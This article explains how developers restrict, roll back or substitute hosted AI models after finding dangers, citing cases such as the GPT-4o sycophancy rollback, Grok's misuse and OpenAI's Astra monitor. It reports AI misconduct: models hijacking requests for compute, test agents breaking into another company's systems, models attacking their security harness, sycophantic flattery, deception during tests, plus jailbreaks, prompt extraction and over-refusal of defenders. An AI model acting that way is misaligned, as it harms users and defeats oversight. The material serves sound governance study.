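# Responding to a dangerous AI model without withdrawing it: restrictions, rollbacks, substitutions and the applications they break

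## What does it mean to correct a model without withdrawing it?

Most companies that develop large language models, the AI systems that answer questions and write text and code, keep their strongest models on computers they control and sell access over the internet. Other companies build products that use these models. If the developer later finds a model dangerous, perhaps because people are using it to plan cyberattacks, it can end all access. It can also keep the model in service but shut out certain users, block certain answers, return to an earlier version, or pass risky requests to a weaker model.

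A *deployment correction* is any action by which a developer limits, changes or removes a model already in use, in response to a danger. The term comes from *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The most drastic correction is *full withdrawal*, which ends all access to a model, for a time or for good. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew its language model Galactica after three days because it made things up. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, neither had been available long enough for other people's software to depend on it.

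A *downstream application* is software built by others that sends requests to the developer's model, such as Khanmigo, the tutoring program of the education charity Khan Academy. Withdrawing a model is disruptive because these applications depend on it.

### The path of a request

Suppose a law firm has a program that sends contracts to a hosted model to find every clause on liability. The program uses an API (application programming interface), a fixed format for requests from one piece of software to another. Each request contains the model's name, some standing instructions, the contract, the question and a description of any tools the model may use. The model's developer can intervene at almost every point between receiving the request and returning the answer.

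How easily a developer can correct a model without withdrawing it depends partly on the name customers use to request it. A *snapshot* is a model name tied to one fixed version, while an *alias* is a name whose underlying version can change. In Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 is a snapshot and claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated version. (Anthropic dropped the dates with its next generation, so claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot even though it looks like an alias.) OpenAI's *Changelog* reports that OpenAI moved its alias chat-latest to a newer version on August 6, 2026, while recommending a different model name for production use. By redirecting an alias, a developer can correct the model for everyone who uses that name without requiring them to change their code. Customers who requested a snapshot are harder to move, because Anthropic,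 for one, promises not to change the weights or configuration behind an existing snapshot.

The standing instructions form the *system prompt*, text that comes before the conversation and tells the model how to behave ("You review contracts for a law firm. Answer with a numbered list."). The customer usually writes it, but the model's developer can add to it. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the company's API adds a line stating the token budget to the system prompt of every request to two of its models. A developer could add a safety instruction the same way.

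Models read and write text in *tokens*, units that are often part of a word ("unenforceable" might become "un", "enforce" and "able"). The *context window* is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account in one request. Instructions, documents and history all count towards it, as do tool definitions and the answer in Anthropic's models. Most of Anthropic's current models have a window of 1 million tokens. Its older ones have 200,000, which its *How large is the Claude API's context window* equates to about 500 pages of text.

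If the developer shrinks the context window, a long contract may no longer fit. Anthropic's API returns an error when an input is too long. OpenAI's does the same by default, but customers can choose *truncation*, which drops part of the input so that the rest fits. The automatic setting drops items from the beginning of the conversation, so the law firm would get an answer, but possibly one produced without the contract.

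The request also has to get past the *safety classifiers*, separate models that check whether a request or answer falls into a prohibited category. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists cyber harm and biological harm among these categories. A classifier can stop a request before the main model has written anything or partway through the answer. A *false positive* is a harmless request that a classifier flags as dangerous. For example, a hospital's security team might trigger one by asking how malware works so that they can remove it. Anthropic warns that harmless work in security, the life sciences and machine learning can set off its classifiers. The developer can make a classifier stricter without retraining the model it guards, but a stricter classifier will tend to stop more harmless work.

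The model behind the classifiers produces its answers using its *weights*, numbers that the developer sets through training. Further training changes the weights, and because every answer depends on them, a change meant for one kind of request can affect others. The model may also call on *tools*, such as a web search or a program that runs code. Software around the model runs the tool and puts the result into the context window. If the developer removes the web search, the model keeps what it learned in training but can no longer look up anything newer.

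The law firm's program then has to interpret the answer it gets back. Anthropic describes several forms a refusal can take. An input that fails the initial checks produces an error code. If a classifier stops the request, the program receives a normal response with a refusal marker. This technically counts as a success, so a monitoring system that only counts errors will miss it. If the main model refuses, the refusal is ordinary text, which a carelessly written program might file as a list of clauses.

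A *silent change* is a change to a model's behaviour that produces neither an error nor a notice. Choosing a snapshot reduces the risk of silent changes but does not remove it. Anthropic keeps the weights fixed but may update the surrounding systems, including the classifiers and the procedure that picks each token. It acknowledges that these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. In March 2026 OpenAI fixed a bug in how GPT-5.4 processes images, and it expected the fix to improve some customers' results without any action on their part. That change was not strictly silent, because OpenAI announced it.

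*OpenAI Responses API changes models' behavior*, a forum post by AI safety researchers, describes versions of OpenAI's models that the researchers had trained on their own examples. These models answered some prompts differently through a newer OpenAI interface than through the older one, even with the randomness setting at zero. The researchers suspected that the new interface encoded prompts differently, but wrote that only OpenAI knew.

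### Earlier versions and other models

Several corrections change which model answers. A *rollback* replaces the current version of a model or system with an earlier one. For example, a developer might release an update in May, find in June that it gives more help with nerve agents than the April version did, and restore the April version. A *partial rollback* does this for only one component, product or group of users. In an example from O'Brien and colleagues, someone has used a model to design a dangerous pathogen. The developer keeps the current model available to a list of safety-critical customers and returns everyone else to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem.

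In *targeted substitution*, a different model serves selected requests or users while the original serves the rest. The substitute need not be an earlier version of the same model. It is often a *fallback model*, which answers when the requested model is unavailable or declines. In one of Anthropic's examples, a classifier stops a request to Claude Fable 5 for cybersecurity reasons and Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, in a response that names the model that wrote it. Customers also use fallback models during ordinary outages.

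A replacement model can be better on average and still get some cases wrong that the old model got right. Each of these cases is called a *negative flip*. If the law firm's old model found the liability clause on page 40 of a lease and the new one misses it, that is a negative flip, even if the new model finds more clauses overall.

### Why a danger may appear only after release

O'Brien and colleagues give two reasons why developers will not always find a model's dangers by testing it before release. The first is that tests miss things. In 2023 the methods for assessing models were immature, and a general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to try them all. Some dangers take time to develop, and others only exist outside the laboratory, where the model interacts with other systems and determined people try to misuse it. The paper also raises the possibility that a deceptive model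 could recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

The second reason is that a deployed model can become more capable. Developers release updates, and they may not test each one as thoroughly as the original. Other people find better ways to use the model, for example by connecting it to tools or running it as an agent, a program that works through a long task by calling the model repeatedly. These discoveries can come quickly compared with the months it takes to train a new model, and they can come long after release, when many applications depend on the model.

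O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case. After a long period of safe use, a company raises the number of requests users may send per hour. Agents that used to stall a few minutes into each hour become practical, and start-ups sell them to ordinary customers. Journalists then discover that a political group is using such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The model's weights have not changed, and a test under the old limit could easily have missed the danger.

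The case is hypothetical, and the paper does not estimate how often dangers emerge this way. But even if they do so only sometimes, a developer needs a plan for after release as well as good tests before it.

### The 2023 framework and its trade-off

The purpose of the paper was to provide such a plan. Its authors modelled the process on incident response in cybersecurity, the routine by which an organisation detects an attack, contains it and recovers. It has four stages:

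- In preparation, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets the thresholds that will trigger a correction, decides who can order one, and agrees on fallback options with customers.
- In monitoring, it gathers data on what the model can do and how people use it, and passes worrying cases to the people who can act.
- In execution, it applies the correction, alerts the authorities and customers, and switches on fallback systems where customers need them.
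- In recovery, it repairs the model, decides whether to restore service, and investigates why its earlier checks failed.

These stages are based on a 2012 guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In April 2025, NIST replaced that guide with *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). According to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Updated Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations*, the new guide is a full rewrite that moves the emphasis from handling individual incidents to making incident response part of an organisation's wider risk management. The four stages are still a sensible order of work, but a developer that wants to follow current cybersecurity practice should also read the new guide.

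The framework also lists measures ranging from blocking individual users to destroying the model. It includes so many because a shutdown can break customers' applications and drive the customers to competitors, and O'Brien and colleagues think it could cause deaths in some industries. A developer that can only do nothing or shut everything down will be tempted to wait for more evidence. Narrower measures disrupt users less, so a developer can take them sooner, even as a precaution.

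But a narrow measure may leave the danger in place. In another of the paper's invented cases, a model starts to return answers unrelated to users' questions. An automatic limit cuts off everyone except a small group of essential customers, but about 15% of that group's requests still get unrelated answers. The model turns out to have been hijacking requests to gain computing power, and the company shuts it down completely. Restricting users could not have fixed this, because they were not the source of the problem. A narrow measure depends on the developer having correctly identified the source of the danger, which it may not know early in an incident.

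Narrow measures can also harm users. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to offer customers a substitute, such as a previous model, but warn in footnote 81 that "some substitutions may not be possible without downstream application failure". Their example is a substitute with a smaller context window, which they say would inevitably invalidate prompts above a certain length. "Inevitably" may be too strong, because some services can truncate a long prompt and still answer, though an answer to a shortened prompt can also be a failure.

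O'Brien (2024), in a summary also titled *Deployment corrections*, cautioned that the framework is only a small part of what AI governance requires.

### Published and stolen weights

Nearly everything above depends on requests passing through the developer's systems. Once someone else has the weights, they can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't redirect an alias or tighten a classifier. For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-source models such as Llama 2 from their framework and call the restrictions "largely unenforceable" for them. If the weights are stolen, the developer can still correct its own hosted version, but not the stolen copy.

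The paper also mentions the possibility, which it treats as hypothetical, that a model could copy itself to other machines without permission. It cites 2023 tests in which GPT-4 and Claude did not appear able to replicate themselves, though they could complete many of the steps. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

Some control over a model can remain after its weights leave the developer. If the developer gives them to a partner company, a contract can require the partner to carry out corrections. Cloud providers can also stop hosting a dangerous model, and most large-scale AI services run on their computers. This does much less to stop someone from running a copy on a small scale with their own hardware.

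A published model can also make a hosted one harder to protect. In a third invented case from the paper, the weights of one company's model leak, and people use it to devise attacks that get past the filters on another company's hosted model. The second company cannot fix the filters fast enough. It considers keeping access open for trusted customers but decides attackers could break into their accounts, so it withdraws the model.

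## Which restrictions can a developer place on a model already in use?

O'Brien and colleagues sort the measures short of a shutdown into four groups, which limit who may use a model, how often they may use it, what the model can do, and what people may use it for. This table uses their grouping, but the right-hand column is an inference from how each measure works.

| Limit on | Main measures | Danger it suits best |
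|---|---|---|
| Users | Blocklists, allowlists | Misuse by people the developer can tell apart from its other customers |
| Frequency | Caps on prompts, tool calls, users or applications | Harm that takes many answers, such as a propaganda campaign |
| Capabilities and features | Output filters, loss of fine-tuning, retraining, limits on autonomy | Harm that a single answer can cause, or a model that acts outside its instructions |
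| Uses | Bans on high-stakes applications, narrower models, limits on tools | A model too unreliable for a sensitive job, or too dangerous with certain tools |

Only retraining and narrowing a model produce new weights. The developer can apply the other restrictions in the software around the model, so these can take effect much sooner.

### Limits on users

Every request to an API carries a key that identifies the customer's account, and the developer can block a customer by rejecting that key. It can also reject requests from certain internet addresses. O'Brien and colleagues cite OpenAI's blocking of users in Italy as an early example.

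A *blocklist* of this kind works well when a few people misuse a model and the developer knows who they are, because other customers are unaffected. But someone who loses an account can often open another or hide their location. It is harder still to block one person who reaches the model through a customer's product, because the key belongs to the customer, who may be serving thousands of other people. If one student uses a tutoring program to write malware, the developer sees only requests from the tutoring company. It could block the company, which would cut off every student, or ask the company which student sent which request. O'Brien and colleagues point out that tracing these indirect users may require identity checks and a data-sharing agreement.

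The developer can also block the wrong people. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* describes an X user who claimed OpenAI had banned their account for cyber abuse after they used its coding tool, Codex, to study the software in Samsung televisions. Nobody has confirmed the claim, but an OpenAI engineer, Tarun Gogineni, wrote that people should not lose their accounts just for reverse engineering a device. He called the blocks largely accidental and said OpenAI was fixing the problem.

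With an *allowlist*, the developer serves only the customers on the list. This works better than blocking attackers when the developer can't identify them or when there are too many to block.

OpenAI used an allowlist for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, OpenAI announced that the model could find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but limit advanced security work to a small group of testers. According to Fortune (2026), the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. These limits applied from the day of release, but OpenAI would need the same mechanism to restrict a model already in use.

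OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved security professionals less restricted models. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that OpenAI verifies members' identities, requires legal statements from them and monitors their use. Since September 1, 2026, individual members have also needed a hardware security key, a physical device for logging in. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, offers general models without the filters that screen other people's security requests. The upper tier, Daybreak Red, offers models that OpenAI has trained for security work.

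An allowlist can preserve a lot of useful work. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, used the company's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions rely on, and that fixes for all four have been released. Blocking this kind of work for everyone would have hindered ENISA as well as attackers.

This disadvantages people who are not on the list. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that the staggered release frustrated users and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised. Even people on the list may find their access too limited. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing a TechCrunch report, says some researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against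 attackers, who can strip the safeguards from models with published weights. How serious this disadvantage is depends on how close the published models come to the restricted ones in capability.

An allowlist is also only as secure as the accounts on it, which is why the company in the invented case of the leaked model decided not to use one. OpenAI says that thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, and an attacker could gain access through any of their accounts. In November 2026 it introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra with further training in security work, and offered it first to selected members of Daybreak Red. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) lists protections against stolen credentials among the safeguards that OpenAI added or strengthened.

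Restricting a model to a list of users can also fail because the list has little to do with the danger. In early January 2026, people on the social network X were asking the chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. On January 8 or 9, X and xAI, the company behind Grok, limited some of Grok's image generation to paying subscribers. The reasoning was that subscribers are easier to hold to account because X has their personal and payment details (Arora, 2026, *Grok AI Image Tools On X Now Locked Behind Paywall*).

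X's restriction of Grok image generation to paid users applied only to people who tagged Grok in a public post. It worked there, according to Verma, in *Elon Musk's X Limits Grok Image Generation to Paid Users After Backlash*. A Reuters reporter who asked Grok on X to put him in a bikini got a message about subscribing. But Gold (2026), in *After 'digital undressing' criticism, Elon Musk's Grok limits some image generation*, found that anyone could still use the "edit image" button on X, and that Grok's own website and app still generated images for free. The restriction therefore stopped non-subscribers from making harmless edits in public posts, such as adding a hat to a picture of their dog, but abusers could still make images by subscribing or by using one of the free routes.

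The British government called the change an insult to victims of sexual violence, and a group of US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. According to a post from Grok's account, xAI was working on blocking such requests entirely, which would restrict the capability instead of the user. xAI still launched more precise image editing tools in August, as iClarified's *xAI Launches 'Imagine Image 2.0' With Advanced Editing Tools for Grok* (2026) reports.

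### Limits on frequency

A *rate limit* caps the number of requests an account may send in an hour or a day. The developer's servers count the requests and return an error once the account exceeds the cap. O'Brien and colleagues list related caps on how many people may use a model, how many applications may run on it, and how many calls it may make to other software.

An invented case shows how a rate limit works. A company has raised its hourly limit, which made agents practical. Besides the campaign against a small country's government, a global network of these agents has been using cyberattacks and deceptive emails to hunt for trade secrets about American computer chips. Nobody knows who is behind the network. The company's security team, which follows the news for such incidents, reports it to the head of security. The company already has a plan for users who find dangerous new ways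 to get more out of a model.

The company restores the limit on prompts per hour for everyone except listed safety-critical customers, such as emergency services and energy companies. It tells customers by email and through the API's website, and informs the authorities. It then discovers that the list omits some safety-critical customers, and contacts them to discuss fallback systems. The company takes several months to find the culprits and put further restrictions in place, then lifts the limit.

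A rate limit suits this danger because the company can't block people it hasn't identified, and because both schemes need agents that send requests all day. The limit would also hurt start-ups that sell agents to ordinary customers, because their products would again stall a few minutes into each hour, for months. The case is invented, so it can't show whether real attackers would give up or real start-ups would survive.

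A limit on requests per hour can slow someone who needs a large volume of output, but it does little unless the developer also stops people from opening many accounts. Suppose a propagandist needs 100,000 different messages and the limit is 50 requests an hour. The job would take 2,000 hours, or almost twelve weeks, with one account, but only 50 hours with 40 accounts.

An hourly rate limit doesn't stop a terrorist who needs only one answer, such as a method for making a nerve agent, if the first request gets it. A limit can still help if filters already stop most attempts. If one disguised request in 200 gets through, an attacker with a single account will need about four hours on average, which gives the developer a chance to notice the failed attempts.

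Grok's image tools already had daily limits before the scandal, according to ARY News' *Grok image generation only available for THESE users* (2026), but the limits did not prevent it. A study cited in Thubron's *Grok image generation is now paywalled on X amid AI "undressing" controversy* found that Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, or about 160,000 a day. At ten images each, 16,000 people could produce that many. A much lower limit would have reduced the total, but one image is enough to humiliate the person in it.

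Rate limits hurt the heaviest users most, whether or not they are doing anything wrong. xAI cut usage allowances for Grok Bot in autumn 2026, and one user ran out four days early, according to TechSpot's *Grok Bot users accuse xAI of an "indirect rug pull"* (2026). Musk blamed unsustainable costs, so this was not a safety measure, but the same cut made for safety reasons would have affected customers in the same way.

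### Limits on what the model will do

When a single answer could cause harm, a developer can block it with an *output filter*, a safety classifier that checks what the model writes. O'Brien and colleagues suggest using one to catch viral genome sequences and code that looks like malware. They argue that the filter should act automatically, because the damage may already be done once the text reaches the user. In principle, harmless requests go through as before.

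Filters fail when attackers find ways to disguise their requests faster than the developer can patch the gaps, as in the leaked-model case. They also struggle with questions that both attackers and defenders ask. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models. Matt Brown, a security consultant quoted by IBTimes UK, said that overcautious safeguards were encouraging him to invest in his own hardware and other models. He used GLM 5.3, a model with published weights, to find hidden Bluetooth commands in the gas monitor on his propane tank. His work was harmless, but a customer with worse intentions could switch models in the same way, and the original developer could not then monitor or restrict them.

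A developer can retrain the model to try to address the dangerous capability itself, which a filter leaves in place. It can fine-tune the model to refuse certain requests. It can use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes the preferred kinds more likely. It can also try concept erasure, which aims to delete a concept from the model's internal workings. O'Brien and colleagues caution that training on human feedback does not remove a dangerous capability and only makes the model less likely to show it.

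OpenAI's own measurements fit that caution. It tested how often its models complete requests for advanced attack techniques, such as getting past a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model before Astra, completed 1.5% of them with filters. Without the filters, in Daybreak Blue, it completed only 2.0%, because the model itself refused the rest. But on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack, the same unfiltered Sol beat OpenAI's specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber in the standard setting. Sol was therefore able to build attacks, and did so when the task was presented in a form it didn't refuse.

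These figures also show why retraining is hard to combine with an allowlist. A developer can switch off a filter for trusted customers, but refusals trained into a model's weights apply to everyone who uses that model. OpenAI had to train a second model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to help its approved researchers. It completed 95.0% of the advanced requests but did worse than Sol at finding flaws and writing them up. OpenAI attributes the worse results to reports that were sometimes shorter and less detailed.

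Retraining can make a model refuse more *jailbreaks*, prompts that try to get around its safeguards, without making it safe. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak requests in its tests, compared with 59% for Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one in twelve, which is a reason to keep the filters behind it. OpenAI also makes Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk. Most customers avoid this stricter setting, but a legitimate researcher whom OpenAI misjudges will get more refusals than a colleague with the same questions.

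Some developers also let customers *fine-tune* a model, or train a version of it further on their own examples. O'Brien and colleagues worry that this could make a model dangerously capable in a particular field, and suggest that developers could remove the feature or retract specific fine-tuned versions. Removing the feature prevents customers from making new dangerous versions but does nothing about those they have already made. Retracting a dangerous version takes it out of use, but the customer loses that model entirely. If the law firm had fine-tuned a model on its own contracts, its program would be sending requests to a model that no longer existed. The firm could switch to the general model, which would not have been trained on those contracts.

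This family also includes smaller context windows, and session resets, which start the conversation afresh after a set number of prompts or answers.

### Limits on autonomy and tools

So far the danger has come mostly from people using the models. But blocking users would not have prevented an incident in summer 2026, when agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into another company's systems, although nobody had told them to.

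A developer can limit a model's autonomy, for example by letting it answer questions but not carry out tasks, or by preventing it from setting itself new goals. The developer can also limit the model's tools, so that the model can't browse the web or operate other software. O'Brien and colleagues class autonomy as a capability and tools as a matter of use, but both limits reduce what a model can do without a person. They also suggest restricting how many users each running copy of a model interacts with, which might make it harder for that copy to carry out a plan involving all of them.

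A developer's control over a tool depends on where the tool runs. If the developer runs the tool itself, as it might with web search, it can switch the tool off. When the tool runs in the customer's own software, the developer can only stop the model from calling it. Either restriction hurts customers whose products rely on the model to take actions. For example, a travel agent's flight-booking program is of little use if the model can only recommend flights.

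A narrower option is to let the model act and interrupt it when something looks wrong. OpenAI attached a monitor to Astra that checks the model's reasoning and actions and stops actions that may be unauthorised. It added the monitor even though Astra had done well in a test modelled on the summer's break-in. The test gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. The monitor still makes sense because the test is OpenAI's own and a model that behaves in a simulation may not always behave elsewhere.

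The monitor disrupts downstream applications more than it disrupts people using ChatGPT or Codex directly. When it pauses a task in either product, it may prompt the user to review the action and continue, but a task run through the API stops. OpenAI warns that this can happen to legitimate work, including long-running agents and tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. If an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database overnight, an interruption could leave the records split between the old database and the new one, and staff might not notice until morning.

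### Limits on uses

A developer can also leave the model as it is and forbid certain uses in its terms of service. O'Brien and colleagues have in mind high-stakes applications, such as self-driving cars, where the failure or removal of the model could cause serious harm. To enforce the ban, the developer has to know who its customers are and what they are building, and be willing to penalise those who break the rule. It can't identify the use from the requests alone, because a question about chest pain may come from a medical student or from a program that decides which patients a hospital sees first.

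Whether a developer should ban high-stakes uses or exempt them from restrictions depends on the danger. In the case of the agents, emergency services kept their full access because outsiders were misusing the model, while emergency services had done nothing wrong and would have suffered badly from an interruption. If the model had started giving unreliable answers instead, emergency services should have been among the first to stop using it. A developer that has listed its safety-critical customers therefore still has to decide, for each danger, whether to exempt them or move them to something else first.

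A developer can also *narrow* the model by training versions for particular jobs and offering those in place of the general one. A model that can only sort insurance claims is of little use to a hacker or to most other customers, so the developer has to train a separate version for each job it wants to keep serving.

Developers also use filters and refusals to enforce usage rules. At launch, Astra's users could ask it for defensive work, such as reviewing code for security flaws, but not for exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. This rule is hard to enforce because defenders and attackers both start by finding the flaw, and a defender may need a working exploit to find out how serious the flaw is.

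OpenAI's new rules on violence allow ChatGPT to end a conversation automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such conversations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (November 1, 2026). OpenAI is also restricting practical information about weapons and security systems for teenagers, even when there is no sign of violent intent.

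The rule for teenagers spares OpenAI the difficult job of judging users' intent, but it will turn away some who are merely curious. It also depends on OpenAI knowing which users are teenagers. There is little evidence yet of how well the measures work. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*.

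## When does returning to an earlier version work?

A rollback takes the dangerous model out of service, whereas most of the restrictions described so far leave it running and limit what people can do with it. Rollbacks work best when the danger came with a recent update, because the developer then has a version from before the problem began, which customers were using recently.

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish containment, which stops the harm from spreading, from remediation, which fixes its cause. A rollback mainly contains the harm. The developer still has to find out what went wrong with the newer version, but can do so while nobody is using it.

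### How a rollback proceeds

The developer first needs a copy of the old version that is ready to answer requests, not just the weights in storage. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), each of the company's models is too large for one chip, so Anthropic splits it across tens of chips or more. A developer that has given all its chips to the new version must free some of them and load the old weights before it can move users back. The developer also needs the old system prompt and settings, and software that can still run the old model.

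Next, the developer changes the rules of the load balancer, the program that decides which server receives each request, so that a growing share of requests goes to the old version. Moving everyone at once is faster but riskier, since the old version may have too few servers or be incompatible with something that has changed since. Anthropic normally tries changes on a small "canary" group first. During a rollback, the developer has to weigh that caution against the harm the current version does in the meantime. If the model is explaining how to make nerve agents, a faster move is justified even if it causes a few hours of errors.

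Even routine traffic changes can make an existing fault worse. In August 2025 a fault at Anthropic was sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for longer inputs, where the answers were worse. On August 29 Anthropic adjusted its load balancing for unrelated reasons, and two days later the misrouted share reached 16% in the worst hour.

The developer then checks that the restored version behaves as it used to and that the dangerous behavior is gone. General tests may not show this. Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults users were complaining about that August, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A developer should therefore rerun the prompts that exposed the danger and keep reading user complaints after the rollback.

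Conversations already under way are harder to deal with. A language model keeps nothing between messages, so the chat software sends it the earlier conversation each time the user writes. This lets the developer switch models between two messages, but the restored model will read the dangerous version's answers as if they were its own. If the dangerous version has spent an hour telling a man that he has discovered a new branch of physics, the restored model may keep encouraging him.

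The developer could instead let existing conversations finish on the newer version, but people already exposed to the danger would remain exposed. Some systems do this by default. Anthropic describes its routing as "sticky", so someone whose request reached a wrong server in August 2025 was likely to reach the same server with their next request. A developer with sticky routing has to deliberately move existing users off the newer version.

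It could also close the conversations or delete part of their history, but users would lose work. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a case in which a model lost part of its history. In March 2026 the company began clearing old reasoning from idle sessions in Claude Code, its programming tool, to make them cheaper to resume. A bug cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less memory of why it had chosen its actions. Users noticed that it repeated itself and made odd choices of tools.

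### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

The best-documented rollback of a whole model is that of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made it much more *sycophantic*, or inclined to please users at the expense of honesty. OpenAI published a short account within days and a longer one on May 2.

OpenAI trains such updates partly by having the model write answers, scoring them with several *reward signals*, and making high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update combined several changes, meant among other things to make better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.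 Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update passed OpenAI's checks before release. Results were generally good on automated tests of the model's personality and of skills such as maths and coding. OpenAI also ran safety tests, but those that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. It then ran an *A/B test*, which compares two versions on different groups of people, and the small number of users who got the update seemed to like it. None of these checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems.

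Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, warned that the model felt slightly off. According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the version, known internally as HH, too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user. Staff opened a chat channel to discuss the problem. But people in the A/B test had been more likely to come back to HH each day, and OpenAI released it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

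The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. Users soon complained. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. More worryingly, VentureBeat (2025) reported that the model praised the clarity of a user pretending to have paranoid delusions. OpenAI acknowledged that the update could also fuel anger, encourage impulsive actions and pose risks to mental health.

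Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. Neither account covers what OpenAI did with conversations that had already begun.

OpenAI did not publish the prompt change in either account. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the model into revealing its instructions before and after the rollback. Goldman (2025) reports in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* that the earlier text told the model to "match the user's vibe", and the later one told it to be direct and avoid flattery. If the text is genuine, the original instructions would have encouraged the behaviour that training had already strengthened.

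OpenAI could make the change in one night because it only had to edit the system prompt. But instructions have a limited effect on habits that come from training. Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour at OpenAI, said after the rollback that system prompts were too blunt a tool to steer something as subtle as polite disagreement. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Goldman that a model taught not to flatter might learn only to avoid obvious flattery. Editing the prompt was a reasonable way to limit the harm for a day or so while OpenAI replaced the weights.

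Afterwards, OpenAI committed to treating behavioural problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release even when the metrics look good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its release checks. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early, give more weight to its testers' impressions, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. These changes address how the bad version came to be released. Only the last would do much for a company whose software depends on the model, because the company would at least know when to look for a change.

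According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the version OpenAI restored, a late March version called GG, was also sycophantic, which OpenAI's accounts leave out. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the restored version as having "more balanced behavior", and it probably was more balanced than HH. But Altman had complained about the last couple of updates, not just the latest. OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose GG's improvements in maths, science and coding over its predecessors.

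GG therefore became the default again for hundreds of millions of people. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025, including three deaths. They do not say how many involved GG, but at least one person they describe, a teenager who died in April, had begun discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March. The cases show that the danger was not confined to the version OpenAI removed, though not what an earlier rollback would have prevented. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, was less likely to validate whatever users said.

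### Reversing only one component

If the fault is not in the model's weights, restoring old weights will disrupt the developer's customers without removing the danger. The developer may need to restore only an earlier version of the system prompt, a classifier or part of the software that runs the model.

xAI attributed Grok's antisemitic and extremist posts of July 2025 to the chatbot's instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that a code change on July 7 accidentally gave the chatbot on X a set of instructions that xAI no longer meant to use. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* adds that the instructions led Grok to mirror the tone of posts on X, even extremist ones, and told it not to avoid politically incorrect statements. After 16 hours xAI disabled the chatbot, then found and removed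 the instructions and reorganised the surrounding code.

xAI combined a partial rollback with a short withdrawal. It could remove a paragraph of text without retraining Grok, but it took the chatbot offline first. That was sensible because the company's first public explanation, from Musk, was that Grok had been too compliant with users, and nobody could rely on a repair until the cause was clear. The fault was itself a kind of accidental rollback, since old instructions had come back into use. Developers need to keep earlier versions available while making sure they aren't put back into use by mistake.

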